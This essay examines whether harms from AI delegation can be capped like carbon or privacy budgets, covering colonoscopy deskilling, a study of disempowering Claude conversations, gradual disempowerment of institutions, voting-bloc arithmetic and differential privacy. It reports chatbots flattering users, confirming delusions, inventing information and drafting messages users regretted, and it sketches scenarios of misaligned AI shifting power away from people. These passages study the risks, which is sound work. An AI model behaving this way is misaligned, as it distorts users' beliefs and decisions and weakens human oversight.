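Suppose a regulator allowed each doctor 500 AI-assisted colonoscopies in a career. One doctor might use them all in two years and do none without AI in that time. Another might spread them over twenty years and do most of her colonoscopies without AI. After two years, the first would be far more likely to be out of practice, yet both would have kept within the cap. If the first doctor then recovered her skill after a few months without AI, the cap would still bar her from using AI again.

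A rule requiring regular unassisted work would address a doctor's present skill rather than her past use of AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without AI. They point out that doctors who put less effort into spotting polyps may put more into other parts of the examination, such as checking blind spots. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

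Doctors working without AI could miss some adenomas. Judging by the combined trials, they would find an adenoma in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies, though many of the missed ones would be tiny. The difference may be smaller in ordinary practice. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients with the software and 41.8 percent without it, and the unit stopped using it. Practicing on a simulator would avoid missing adenomas in patients, if the skill carries over to real colonoscopies.

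The Polish study also gives a reason to doubt that unassisted days are enough. Those doctors did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, but their detection rate still fell. Either something else caused the fall, or ordinary work without AI did not protect their skills. A hospital that required unassisted days would therefore have to check whether they were working.

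Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. This measures unassisted detection directly rather than inferring it from a count of assisted procedures, but it takes a long time to detect a decline in one doctor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 22 percent, a hospital would need more than 800 unassisted colonoscopies by the same doctor before AI and another 800 afterwards. By pooling its doctors' results, it could detect a general decline much sooner, but it would not know which doctors needed practice.

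## Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

A hospital can judge how well a doctor works without AI by counting the adenomas she finds, but there is no similar measure for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. Good advice for one person may be wrong for another who values different things. Anyone studying whether such conversations do harm first has to define harm for decisions that have no right answer.

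*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) proposed a definition and applied it to about 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer site in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might lead her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might have it write her public comment and then submit the comment even though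 it misstates her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values or what they did afterward, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation creates an opening for one of these three distortions. They compare it to the position of doctors, who could disempower patients because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their illness, but who mostly use that position in their patients' interest.

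A small AI model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe" on each measure. Anthropic published a summary with these approximate rates:

| Potential to distort | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
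| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Distorted actions were the rarest of the three kinds among severe cases, but the most common when moderate cases are included.

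The rates also varied by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those about health and wellness. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations.

These are rough estimates. Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations exactly matched one person's ratings 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective judgment, but it leaves the rarest categories uncertain. If the model wrongly rated 1 percent of the 110,000 conversations as severe distortions of belief, those errors would account for nearly all the severe cases it reported.

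Some users showed signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 1 in 5,600, the user regretted an action the chatbot had prompted. Several had sent messages it drafted to partners or relatives, and one theme in their reactions was "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

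### More flagged conversations, and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why the rates rose. Risky topics became more common over the period, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise. The rise coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, over several months, with no jump on the release date. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who give ratings may also have changed, or they may have had fewer basic failures to complain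 about as the models improved, so that a larger share of ratings concerned other things. The researchers suspect that several of these causes contributed.

Whatever its cause, the trend is in the share of conversations that were worrying, so it does not show that anything built up in a particular person. New users who each had one worrying conversation could have produced the same trend.

Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs up than average on all three measures. Ratings fell below average when people showed regret about their actions or judgments, but those who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A regulator who waited for complaints would therefore miss many of the people whose beliefs were furthest from the truth.

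### Whether repeated instances compound

A single such conversation may seem harmless, but Sharma and colleagues write that the effects of repeated ones compound. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs, or on values that aren't hers, ends up in situations that reflect them. Over time her circumstances become less likely to suit her, and she may not realize it, much as people can lose themselves in a relationship for decades.

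Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot agrees that the sister is manipulative and drafts a cold reply. The woman sends it, and her sister stops calling. The next time she asks the chatbot about her family, she has new evidence that her sister doesn't care and one fewer person to tell her otherwise.

If this is how it works, the order of events matters. Bad advice about whom to trust could shape many later decisions if a person gets it at twenty, but would shape few at seventy.

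The mechanism is plausible, but the study contains no evidence for it across conversations because the researchers looked at each transcript in isolation. Within conversations, they found that most of those where beliefs were at stake got worse as users built on each confirmation, while the level mostly stayed the same when users were handing over value judgments or actions.

Some forces also work against compounding. Friends object, bad advice sometimes fails obviously, and not everyone who asks for advice follows it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but that neither changed what they did when they had a financial stake in the choice.

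To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, record what each person valued at the start, and randomly vary how often people took personal questions to a chatbot. They could also vary the timing, as climate modellers do with emissions, so that some people had a hundred conversations in a month and others had them over a year.

The closest existing trials last only weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), American adults discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. People whose chatbot always took their side came to see it as nearly as good a source of advice as their friends and family. The gap between their ratings of the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who had a neutral chatbot. This shift appeared early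 and then persisted, so it looks more like a step than a steady accumulation. Only the feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to varying total exposure. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 talked to one only once. Among the daily users, those who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Over the same four weeks, the novelty wore off. People first found chatbots that behaved like a friend 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but only 4 points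 more by the twentieth session.

A study lasting years would also lose many of its participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. About a year later only 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Statistical corrections help, but if the people who fared worst were the least likely to reply, any estimate of long-term harm would be unreliable.

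Researchers would also have to choose carefully what to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that accepting advice is a poor measure of lost agency. It recommends checking whether people understood the purpose of the advice, considered real alternatives and could have refused.

### A thousand people or one

If a thousand people each ask a chatbot once whether to end a relationship, and do as it says, they delegate a thousand decisions in total, but each still runs their own life apart from that one choice. A person who asks it a thousand times what to do about her marriage, job, children and friends, and obeys every time, delegates the same number of decisions but has more or less stopped running her own life.

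Let $h(n)$ be the harm to a person who hands over $n$ personal decisions. The total harm is $1{,}000 \times h(1)$ in the first case and $h(1{,}000)$ in the second. If the first handover does one unit of harm, the comparison depends entirely on how each handover affects the next:

| Harm from each further handover | A thousand people, once each | One person, a thousand times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent less than the one before | 1,000 | 100 |
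| The same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent more than the one before | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 1 percent more than the one before | 1,000 | 2.1 million |

No experiment has come close to distinguishing these rows, and compounding of even 1 percent would make the total meaningless.

How risk is distributed matters even when the total expected harm is the same. If cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, 1,000 millisieverts cause the same expected number of deaths whether one astronaut receives them all or a thousand people receive one each. An astronaut's career limit keeps one person from bearing all of that risk.

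Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, or about 28 million a year. The published rates don't show whether those conversations would involve 28 million people once each or the same 76,000 people every day.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and found evidence that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. The heaviest users also showed more signs of dependence, which an average over all users would have hidden.

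A cap per person would deal with concentration, and the ChatGPT study shows that a company can link conversations to accounts without anyone reading them. But someone who reached her limit could open another company's chatbot. It is also unclear whether heavy use causes the trouble. The same research included a 28-day trial with 981 people. According to the updated results in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the type of chatbot and conversation they were assigned had no significant effect on their well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already. A cap would be hardest on people like the users in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) who said they turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional.

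### Delegation that does no harm

Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. By their definition, the loss is disempowering only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what is important to her or to act on it. They say the same of deference, as when children defer to their parents or adults choose to let someone else decide.

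A count of delegations therefore includes many harmless ones. Someone who doesn't care about wine can let a chatbot pick a bottle every week for life and give up nothing she values, while a single letter can disempower the woman with the forest. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would have to know what each person values, which logs don't record.

The count also leaves out some of the worst cases, because the user may never have asked the chatbot to decide anything. For example, a man may become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him because a chatbot keeps agreeing that they are. Most of the potential to distort beliefs came from chatbots endorsing what users already thought.

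In a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026, Stanford University researchers studied how people divide work with Claude. More than half of conversations involved delegating something consequential, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The person still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude produced. These two groups must overlap, so in at least roughly a quarter of conversations, someone delegated a consequential task and set the direction themselves.

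The harm from a request depends on which model answers it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 gave excessively agreeable answers about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. If a regulator had calculated a safe number of conversations about relationships for Opus 4.6, that number would have been out of date as soon as Opus 4.7 arrived.

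## Shared influence over institutions

A person who lets a chatbot run her life bears most of the harm herself, but when a member of parliament lets one decide how she votes, most of the consequences fall on other people, who may never have used AI. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, but they regard the loss of influence over whole institutions as a more permanent and structural form of it. If delegation uses up anything that a budget ought to protect, shared influence over institutions is probably the most important candidate, though it is very hard to add up.

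### Why institutions have mostly served people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep economies, cultures and states working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is the influence people have because institutions need them. For example, a government that lives on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

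Companies need workers, pay them wages, and compete to sell them what they want. As of January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for work had stayed near 60 percent of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make things for them.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas need human followers. A community that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to weaken or die out, which limits the harm the ideology can do. Once AI systems can write, spread and respond to material themselves, an idea can keep circulating whatever happens to the people who believe it.

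States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or a similar resource and can therefore neglect its citizens.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A company automates because its competitors have done so, and a ministry because automation is cheaper. The evidence that institutions neglect people they don't need is mixed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them generously, partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s, but its democratic institutions formed before it found the oil, when the state still depended on its taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026)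 draws a similar lesson, arguing that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A tax passed ten years later might raise just as much money but leave citizens with less say over how the government spends it.

### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the state, the economy and culture, which might be expected to keep each in check, can also spread a loss of human influence from one to the next. Suppose AI companies take over much of a country's office work. They then have more money relative to households, which they can spend on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. With weaker limits, they can take over more work. The tobacco industry used its money in much the same way for decades to influence both laws and attitudes.

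Repairing one loss can also make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, households can again buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government also regulates AI-generated media to protect the public, it gains power over what people read.

Some of the loss can come before the handover. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer train as accountants, and firms stop teaching beginners. A few years later, firms have to give the work to AI because they can't find accountants. A count of delegated decisions would not have risen while the supply of accountants was shrinking.

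Feedback of this kind changes how a stock accumulates. In the formula for an accumulating pollutant, $\beta$ is the share of last year's stock that survives, so it is at most 1. If lost influence causes further losses, $\beta$ is greater than 1. If $\beta$ is 1.1, one unit of influence lost in the first year grows to about 16 units by year 30, while a unit lost in year 30 is still one unit. Two countries could therefore hand over the same number of decisions in those thirty years but lose very different amounts of influence because one started earlier, and a regulator who only counted the handovers would miss the difference.

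*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and the resulting conflicts can reverse a trend or send countries in different directions. If resistance won back a tenth of the accumulated loss each year, $\beta$ would be 0.9, and only about 0.05 of the unit lost in the first year would remain by year 30, so a yearly limit would be enough.

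Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down resistance, because those who refuse to automate lose ground to those who don't. This seems convincing for companies in the same market, but less so for companies under one government, which can set the same rules for all of them. Governments compete too, but there are far fewer of them. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for human influence or shown that it would stay the same for long, so for now people have to judge which kind of feedback is stronger.

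### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues list quantities that researchers could track. Sorting these into flows and stocks shows which ones a regulator could put in a cumulative budget:

| Indicator | Flow or stock |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of economic output | Share of a flow |
| AI's share of economic output | Share of a flow |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Share of a flow |
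| Share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI | Share of a flow |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Flow |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Stock |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Stock |
| Complexity of legislation | Stock, if measured for all laws in force |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Flow if measured by cases handled, stock if measured by systems installed |
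| How well elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence policy | Neither |

A regulator could cap AI's share of major company decisions in any given year, but adding the shares across years would not give a useful total. If AI makes 40 percent of these decisions one year and 45 percent the next, the sum of 85 percent means nothing. Unsupervised spending by AI does have a meaningful total in dollars, but that total would count a dollar spent on office chairs the same as a dollar spent on lobbying.

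The stocks in the table are real, but people can reduce them: a parliament can simplify its laws, and someone can stop talking to an AI companion. The stocks are also only loosely connected to influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legal complexity as a proxy for whether people can understand the law, but a citizen with a good AI adviser might understand a complicated tax code better than she once understood a simple one.

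The last indicator is closest to what people care about. Researchers could track whether policy changes follow changes in public opinion less often over time. But this could happen for reasons unrelated to AI, and researchers couldn't tell how many handovers had caused it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

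### One AI model in a body of 101 members

Voting is a useful test because influence over a vote has an exact definition. Suppose a body of 101 members decides by simple majority, and each member votes yes or no at random, independently of the others. A member is on the winning side if at least 50 of the other 100 vote her way, which happens 54 percent of the time.

Now suppose $b$ members always vote as one AI model recommends. They need $51-b$ votes from the other $101-b$ members, so their chance of winning is

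$$P(b) = \Pr\left[X \ge 51-b\right], \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\left(101-b,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

| Members who follow the model | Chance that they win | Gain from the last ten members | Chance that one independent member decides the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | | 8.0% |
| 11 | 88% | 34 points | 4.3% |
| 21 | 99% | 11 points | 0.6% |
| 31 | 99.99% | 1 point | 0.01% |

The first ten handovers matter about three times as much as the next ten, and the ten after that hardly matter. If a regulator charged the same price for each handover, it would charge far too little for the early ones and far too much for the late ones.

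The last column shows how delegation by some members reduces the influence of those who delegate nothing. When 21 members follow the model, each of the other 80 is about one-fourteenth as likely to decide a vote as before.

The chance of deciding a vote is a standard measure of voting power. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in the 1960s. When everyone votes at random, a member's chance of being on the winning side is 50 percent plus half her voting power, so a power of 8 percent gives her a 54 percent chance.

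In *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, Leech and Leech (2004) applied this measure to a body of 100 members and found the same pattern. A block's power nearly reaches its maximum long before the block has a majority, and independent members have almost no power left once the block has more than about 20 members.

In the blocks that Leech and Leech studied, as in political parties, members first vote among themselves on how the block should vote. Each member gives up her independence but gains a share of the block's greater voting power. A member's voting power is greatest in a block of 13, where it is 19 percent, more than twice what she would have if everyone voted alone. Members who follow an AI model get no such share, because they have no vote on what it recommends. The power goes to whoever controls the model's recommendations, or to nobody if its leanings are an accident of training.

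A model's influence depends on how many members follow the same advice, which a count of handovers doesn't measure. If 21 members follow 21 unrelated systems, they form no block, and each system's recommendation wins only 54 percent of the time. If 42 members delegate, 21 to one model and 21 to a rival that gives unrelated advice, the two blocks cancel each other out whenever the models disagree. Overall, each model's recommendation wins about 75 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a single model with 21 followers and no rival. Leech and Leech likewise found that two large blocks of similar size greatly reduce each other's power. But if the two models usually give the same advice, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar material, their 42 followers act as one block and win practically every vote.

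Real legislators don't vote at random. If party discipline has already settled a vote, 11 members who follow a model may change nothing. The order of importance can also change. Suppose each of the other members has a 60 percent chance of opposing whatever the model recommends:

| Members who follow the model | Chance that they win if others vote at random | Chance that they win if others lean against them |
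|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 11 | 88% | 22% |
| 21 | 99% | 71% |
| 31 | 99.99% | 98% |

With this much opposition, the second ten members to follow the model add the most influence. So how much influence the next member adds depends on how everyone else would vote, as well as on how many members already follow the model.

### When the fallback goes first

The order of events can matter even when two places delegate the same things. Suppose two countries each give all their disability assessments to the same AI system. In both, a test shows that the system wrongly rejects people whose condition varies from day to day.

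The first country runs this test while it still employs its human assessors. They take back the affected cases, and the agency lets them go only after the supplier fixes the fault. The second country dismisses its assessors first, to pay for the system, and runs the test a year later. By then the assessors have found other jobs, and training new ones takes three years. People need their benefits in the meantime, so the agency keeps using a system it knows is faulty, and the supplier has little reason to hurry.

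Both countries handed over the same decisions, ran the same test and dismissed the same number of people. A cumulative budget would count the same amount of delegation against each of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep it or get it back. A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over anything for a few hours but will almost certainly recover all of it. A parliament may be in the opposite position if it can still overrule its AI advisers but the last officials who could draft a law without them are retiring.

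In their account, gradual delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people transfer important decisions, lose meaningful influence as a result, and then lose every realistic way of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. Failure to recover influence by a certain date doesn't alone prove that people never will. By this standard, the second country is in trouble but has not permanently lost control, since it could have new assessors in three years.

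A rule against dismissing staff until the system had passed its tests would have prevented the trouble, and enforcing it would not require a running total. Across a whole society, though, an agency's ability to reverse its dismissals depends on what other agencies have done. The first agency to dismiss its assessors can hire replacements from its neighbours. If every agency dismisses them within a few years, there will be nobody left to hire and eventually nobody to train beginners. The last dismissals are then much harder to reverse than the first, although each looked the same when it happened. The people who can still do the work are a real stock that delegation can use up. But a regulator could count them directly and require a minimum number, which would be more reliable than estimating how many remain from the number of decisions AI has made.

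### Who would lose influence

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that AI could greatly weaken most people's influence, but not that everyone would lose it. He argues that some people would still own the companies and machines even if nobody earned wages. Owners could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Wealth would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still hold it.

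Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control, unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims the developers didn't intend. They could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen, and they are few enough to agree to stop it. He guesses that a future in which all people lose influence despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

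One weakness in this argument is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Today someone who loses her savings can usually fall back on a wage. If wages disappeared, she would have nothing to fall back on, so the government could put far more pressure on her by threatening her property.

People can also keep formal authority after they have lost real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king does not decide what anyone pays. But the example also supports Davidson, because English kings did not lose their power through a slow, unnoticed drift, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war over it.

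For most people it would make little difference whether they lost their influence to a few hundred owners of AI companies or to nobody in particular, but the remedies would differ. If a few owners held the power, a government could try to spread ownership more widely, and might not need to limit delegation at all.

Davidson tried to write a more convincing version of the scenario himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. People who let AI pursue its own aims get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They choose AI systems that play down the long-term risks. Cautious people keep some wealth and influence, but their share shrinks over time. Davidson found this version more persuasive than he had expected. The scenario depends on beliefs and competition reinforcing each other, so a regulator who only counted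 delegated decisions would miss much of the process.

He also disputes that handing over decisions is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI is well aligned, keeping decisions from it could be a serious mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible point that people could keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A passenger who wants to get home doesn't need to fly the plane. On this view, a cap on handovers would prevent good ones as well as bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open research question how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

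Davidson suggests leaving much of the problem for later, because a gradual loss would give people time to see what was going wrong. By then they would understand the problem far better than they can now, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond.

Waiting makes sense as long as people can still take decisions back when they notice the harm. In the disability example, only the first country could find out late that its system was faulty and still take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose their usual means of correcting mistakes as the process goes on. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise a similar concern that armed forces might not detect a loss of human influence until they had already given up authority. Anyone who wants to wait should therefore first make sure that the fallback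 still works.

### A cautious cap

A supporter of budgets can concede that the effects of handovers don't simply add together and still defend a cap. Engineers limit many things whose harm isn't proportional to the amount. A bridge might carry 40 tonnes without damage and collapse at 100, so a 30-tonne limit keeps it safe without anyone having to work out how much harm each tonne does. A regulator could likewise cap delegation far below any level that might endanger human influence, and accept that the cap would also rule out some harmless uses.

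This reply is good. A government needs proportionality to price the units and share them out fairly, but not to stay safe. For safety, it needs to know roughly where the danger begins. Engineers know this for bridges because they have tested steel until it broke.

In the voting example, the cap depends on how the other members vote. Suppose the model's followers must not win more than three votes in four. If the other members vote at random, at most six members may follow the model. If each of the others has a 60 percent chance of opposing it, as many as 21 may. A cautious regulator would choose six. To calculate the cap, she needs to know the size of the body, the voting rule, how the other members vote, who follows which model, and which models tend to give the same advice. The first two are public, and she could estimate the third from past votes. For the last two, she would probably need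 access to members' records and to the models themselves.

For a whole society, all of this is much less clear. Sienicki and Sienicki use an S-shaped curve to illustrate how several changes together could produce a steep rise in harm, and stress that they have not fitted it to any data. A simplified version with a single variable shows what a regulator would have to find out:

$$h(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(n-m)/s}}$$

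Here $n$ is the percentage of important decisions that AI makes, and $h$ is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The midpoint $m$ is the percentage at which harm reaches one half, and $s$ sets how gradual the rise is, with a small $s$ meaning a sudden one. To keep the harm below 0.05, the regulator must set the cap at $m - 2.94s$:

| Midpoint of the curve | Cap if the rise is sudden ($s = 5$) | Cap if the rise is gradual ($s = 10$) |
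|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 41% |
| 50% | 35% | 21% |
| 30% | 15% | 1% |

A regulator who could not rule out any of these six cases would have to choose 1 percent, which is close to a ban. If AI already made more than 1 percent of important decisions, she would have to order people to take some of them back. A better estimate of either number could make the cap much higher, so research on where the danger begins would be very useful both to people who want to delegate and to people who don't.

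Research on where the thresholds lie has barely started. Kulveit and colleagues raise the question but leave it open. Fujimoto and Benz also think that researchers still have to find the thresholds, and note that gradual disempowerment has no formal definition yet. Experiments would be difficult because researchers can't test societies until their citizens lose control, the way engineers test steel beams until they break. Smaller bodies would be more practical to study first. Researchers could ask town councils or company boards to make some decisions with one shared model, some with several different models and some with none, and then measure how often members still changed the outcome.

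A regulator would also have to check that people obeyed the cap. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a nuclear arms treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. But no instrument can show whether an official made a decision herself or signed what a model had written.

The lower the cap, the more people would gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about all limits on AI influence, and add that countries that adopted them might fall behind countries that didn't. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, useful while people work on something more lasting.

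Even a well-placed cautious cap would probably not be cumulative. The sign on the bridge limits only the weight on it at one time. In the body of 101 members, someone who stops following the model makes room for another member to start. A cap on the share of decisions that AI currently makes, or on how many officials rely on the same model, would work the same way. Justifying a lifetime cap would require evidence that past handovers keep weakening human influence even after people have taken the decisions back.

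## The privacy budget in differential privacy

An agency cannot take back a published statistic, so each release adds to what outsiders can work out about the people in the data. Computer scientists have found a way to measure this loss of privacy and cap the total. Unlike warming or a radiation dose, the harm is not physical, so in that respect it is closer to delegation.

### How harmless statistics add up

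Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids publishing figures for a single business, so the statistical agency publishes only totals that cover two. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Businesses covered | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both in North Bend | 17 |
| Both in South Bend | 29 |
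| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 14 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 21 |

Adding the first total to the last and subtracting the fourth gives 24. This result counts the employees of North Bend's brewery twice and no one else, so the brewery has 12 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction. An official who checked the totals one at a time would have approved all five.

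*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many staff are being treated for cancer. If the count goes up on the day someone is hired, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

### Measuring the loss

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each figure before anyone sees it. A parameter called epsilon (ε) limits how much the result can depend on any one person. For any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and for any possible result,

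$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{her real record}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result} \mid \text{a different record})$$

If ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about her. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with one record as with the other. An outsider who initially thought yes and no equally likely could become at most 52.5 percent sure of her answer, even if he already knew everyone else's.

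A smaller ε requires more noise. For a simple count, the standard method at ε = 0.1 changes the figure by 10 on average. That hardly matters for a town of 10,000 people, but it makes a count of 12 brewery workers useless.

The definition covers only what a person's own record reveals. If the census shows that most people on a street are over 65, a reader can guess that a particular resident is too, and could have guessed it even if that resident had never filled in the form.

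### Why the losses add up

If an agency publishes two figures, each with independent noise and an ε of 0.1, the pair of results can be at most $e^{0.1} \times e^{0.1} = e^{0.2}$ times as likely with one record as with the other. The epsilons add because the ratios multiply, a rule called basic composition. So $k$ releases at ε each use at most $k\varepsilon$ of the privacy budget, and a hundred releases at 0.1 use at most 10.

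That limit is very cautious. To reach it, the noise would have to come out in the most revealing way every time, and in Steinke's example the chance of this is 1 in $2^k$. Normally some results point towards the truth and others away from it, so they partly cancel out. An agency that accepts a small probability δ of exceeding the limit can therefore use a lower one. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual formula, known as advanced composition:

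$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With 100 releases at 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9.

| Releases at 0.1 each | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

For fewer than about 29 releases, simple addition gives the lower limit. Both limits are valid, so the agency can use whichever is lower.

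The totals are upper bounds on the loss of privacy, not estimates of it. For the same hundred releases, Steinke's results put the average loss at no more than 0.5, one-twentieth of the simple sum, and the real loss could be smaller still. The carbon budget, by contrast, relies on an estimate of how much warming a tonne causes, which could be too high or too low. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how mathematicians keep tightening the privacy bounds. A better theorem can lower the total for statistics that an agency published years ago but can't raise it, because the old bound remains true.

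### The 2020 US census

The mathematics does not determine how large the total should be. A committee of senior career officials at the US Census Bureau chose it for the 2020 census. The Bureau has to publish figures detailed enough for states to draw voting districts, but federal law forbids it to identify anyone. In the previous three censuses, it had swapped some households' records between places. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Bureau had to keep the details of the swapping secret, so researchers could not calculate how it affected their results. With differential privacy, the Bureau could publish the whole method except the random numbers.

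Trial versions in late 2020 used a total ε of about 4.5. According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, many users found the errors unacceptable. The Bureau raised the total to 12.2 for a trial in April 2021, but users again asked for more accuracy. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced a final total of 19.61 for the redistricting tables, with 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing.

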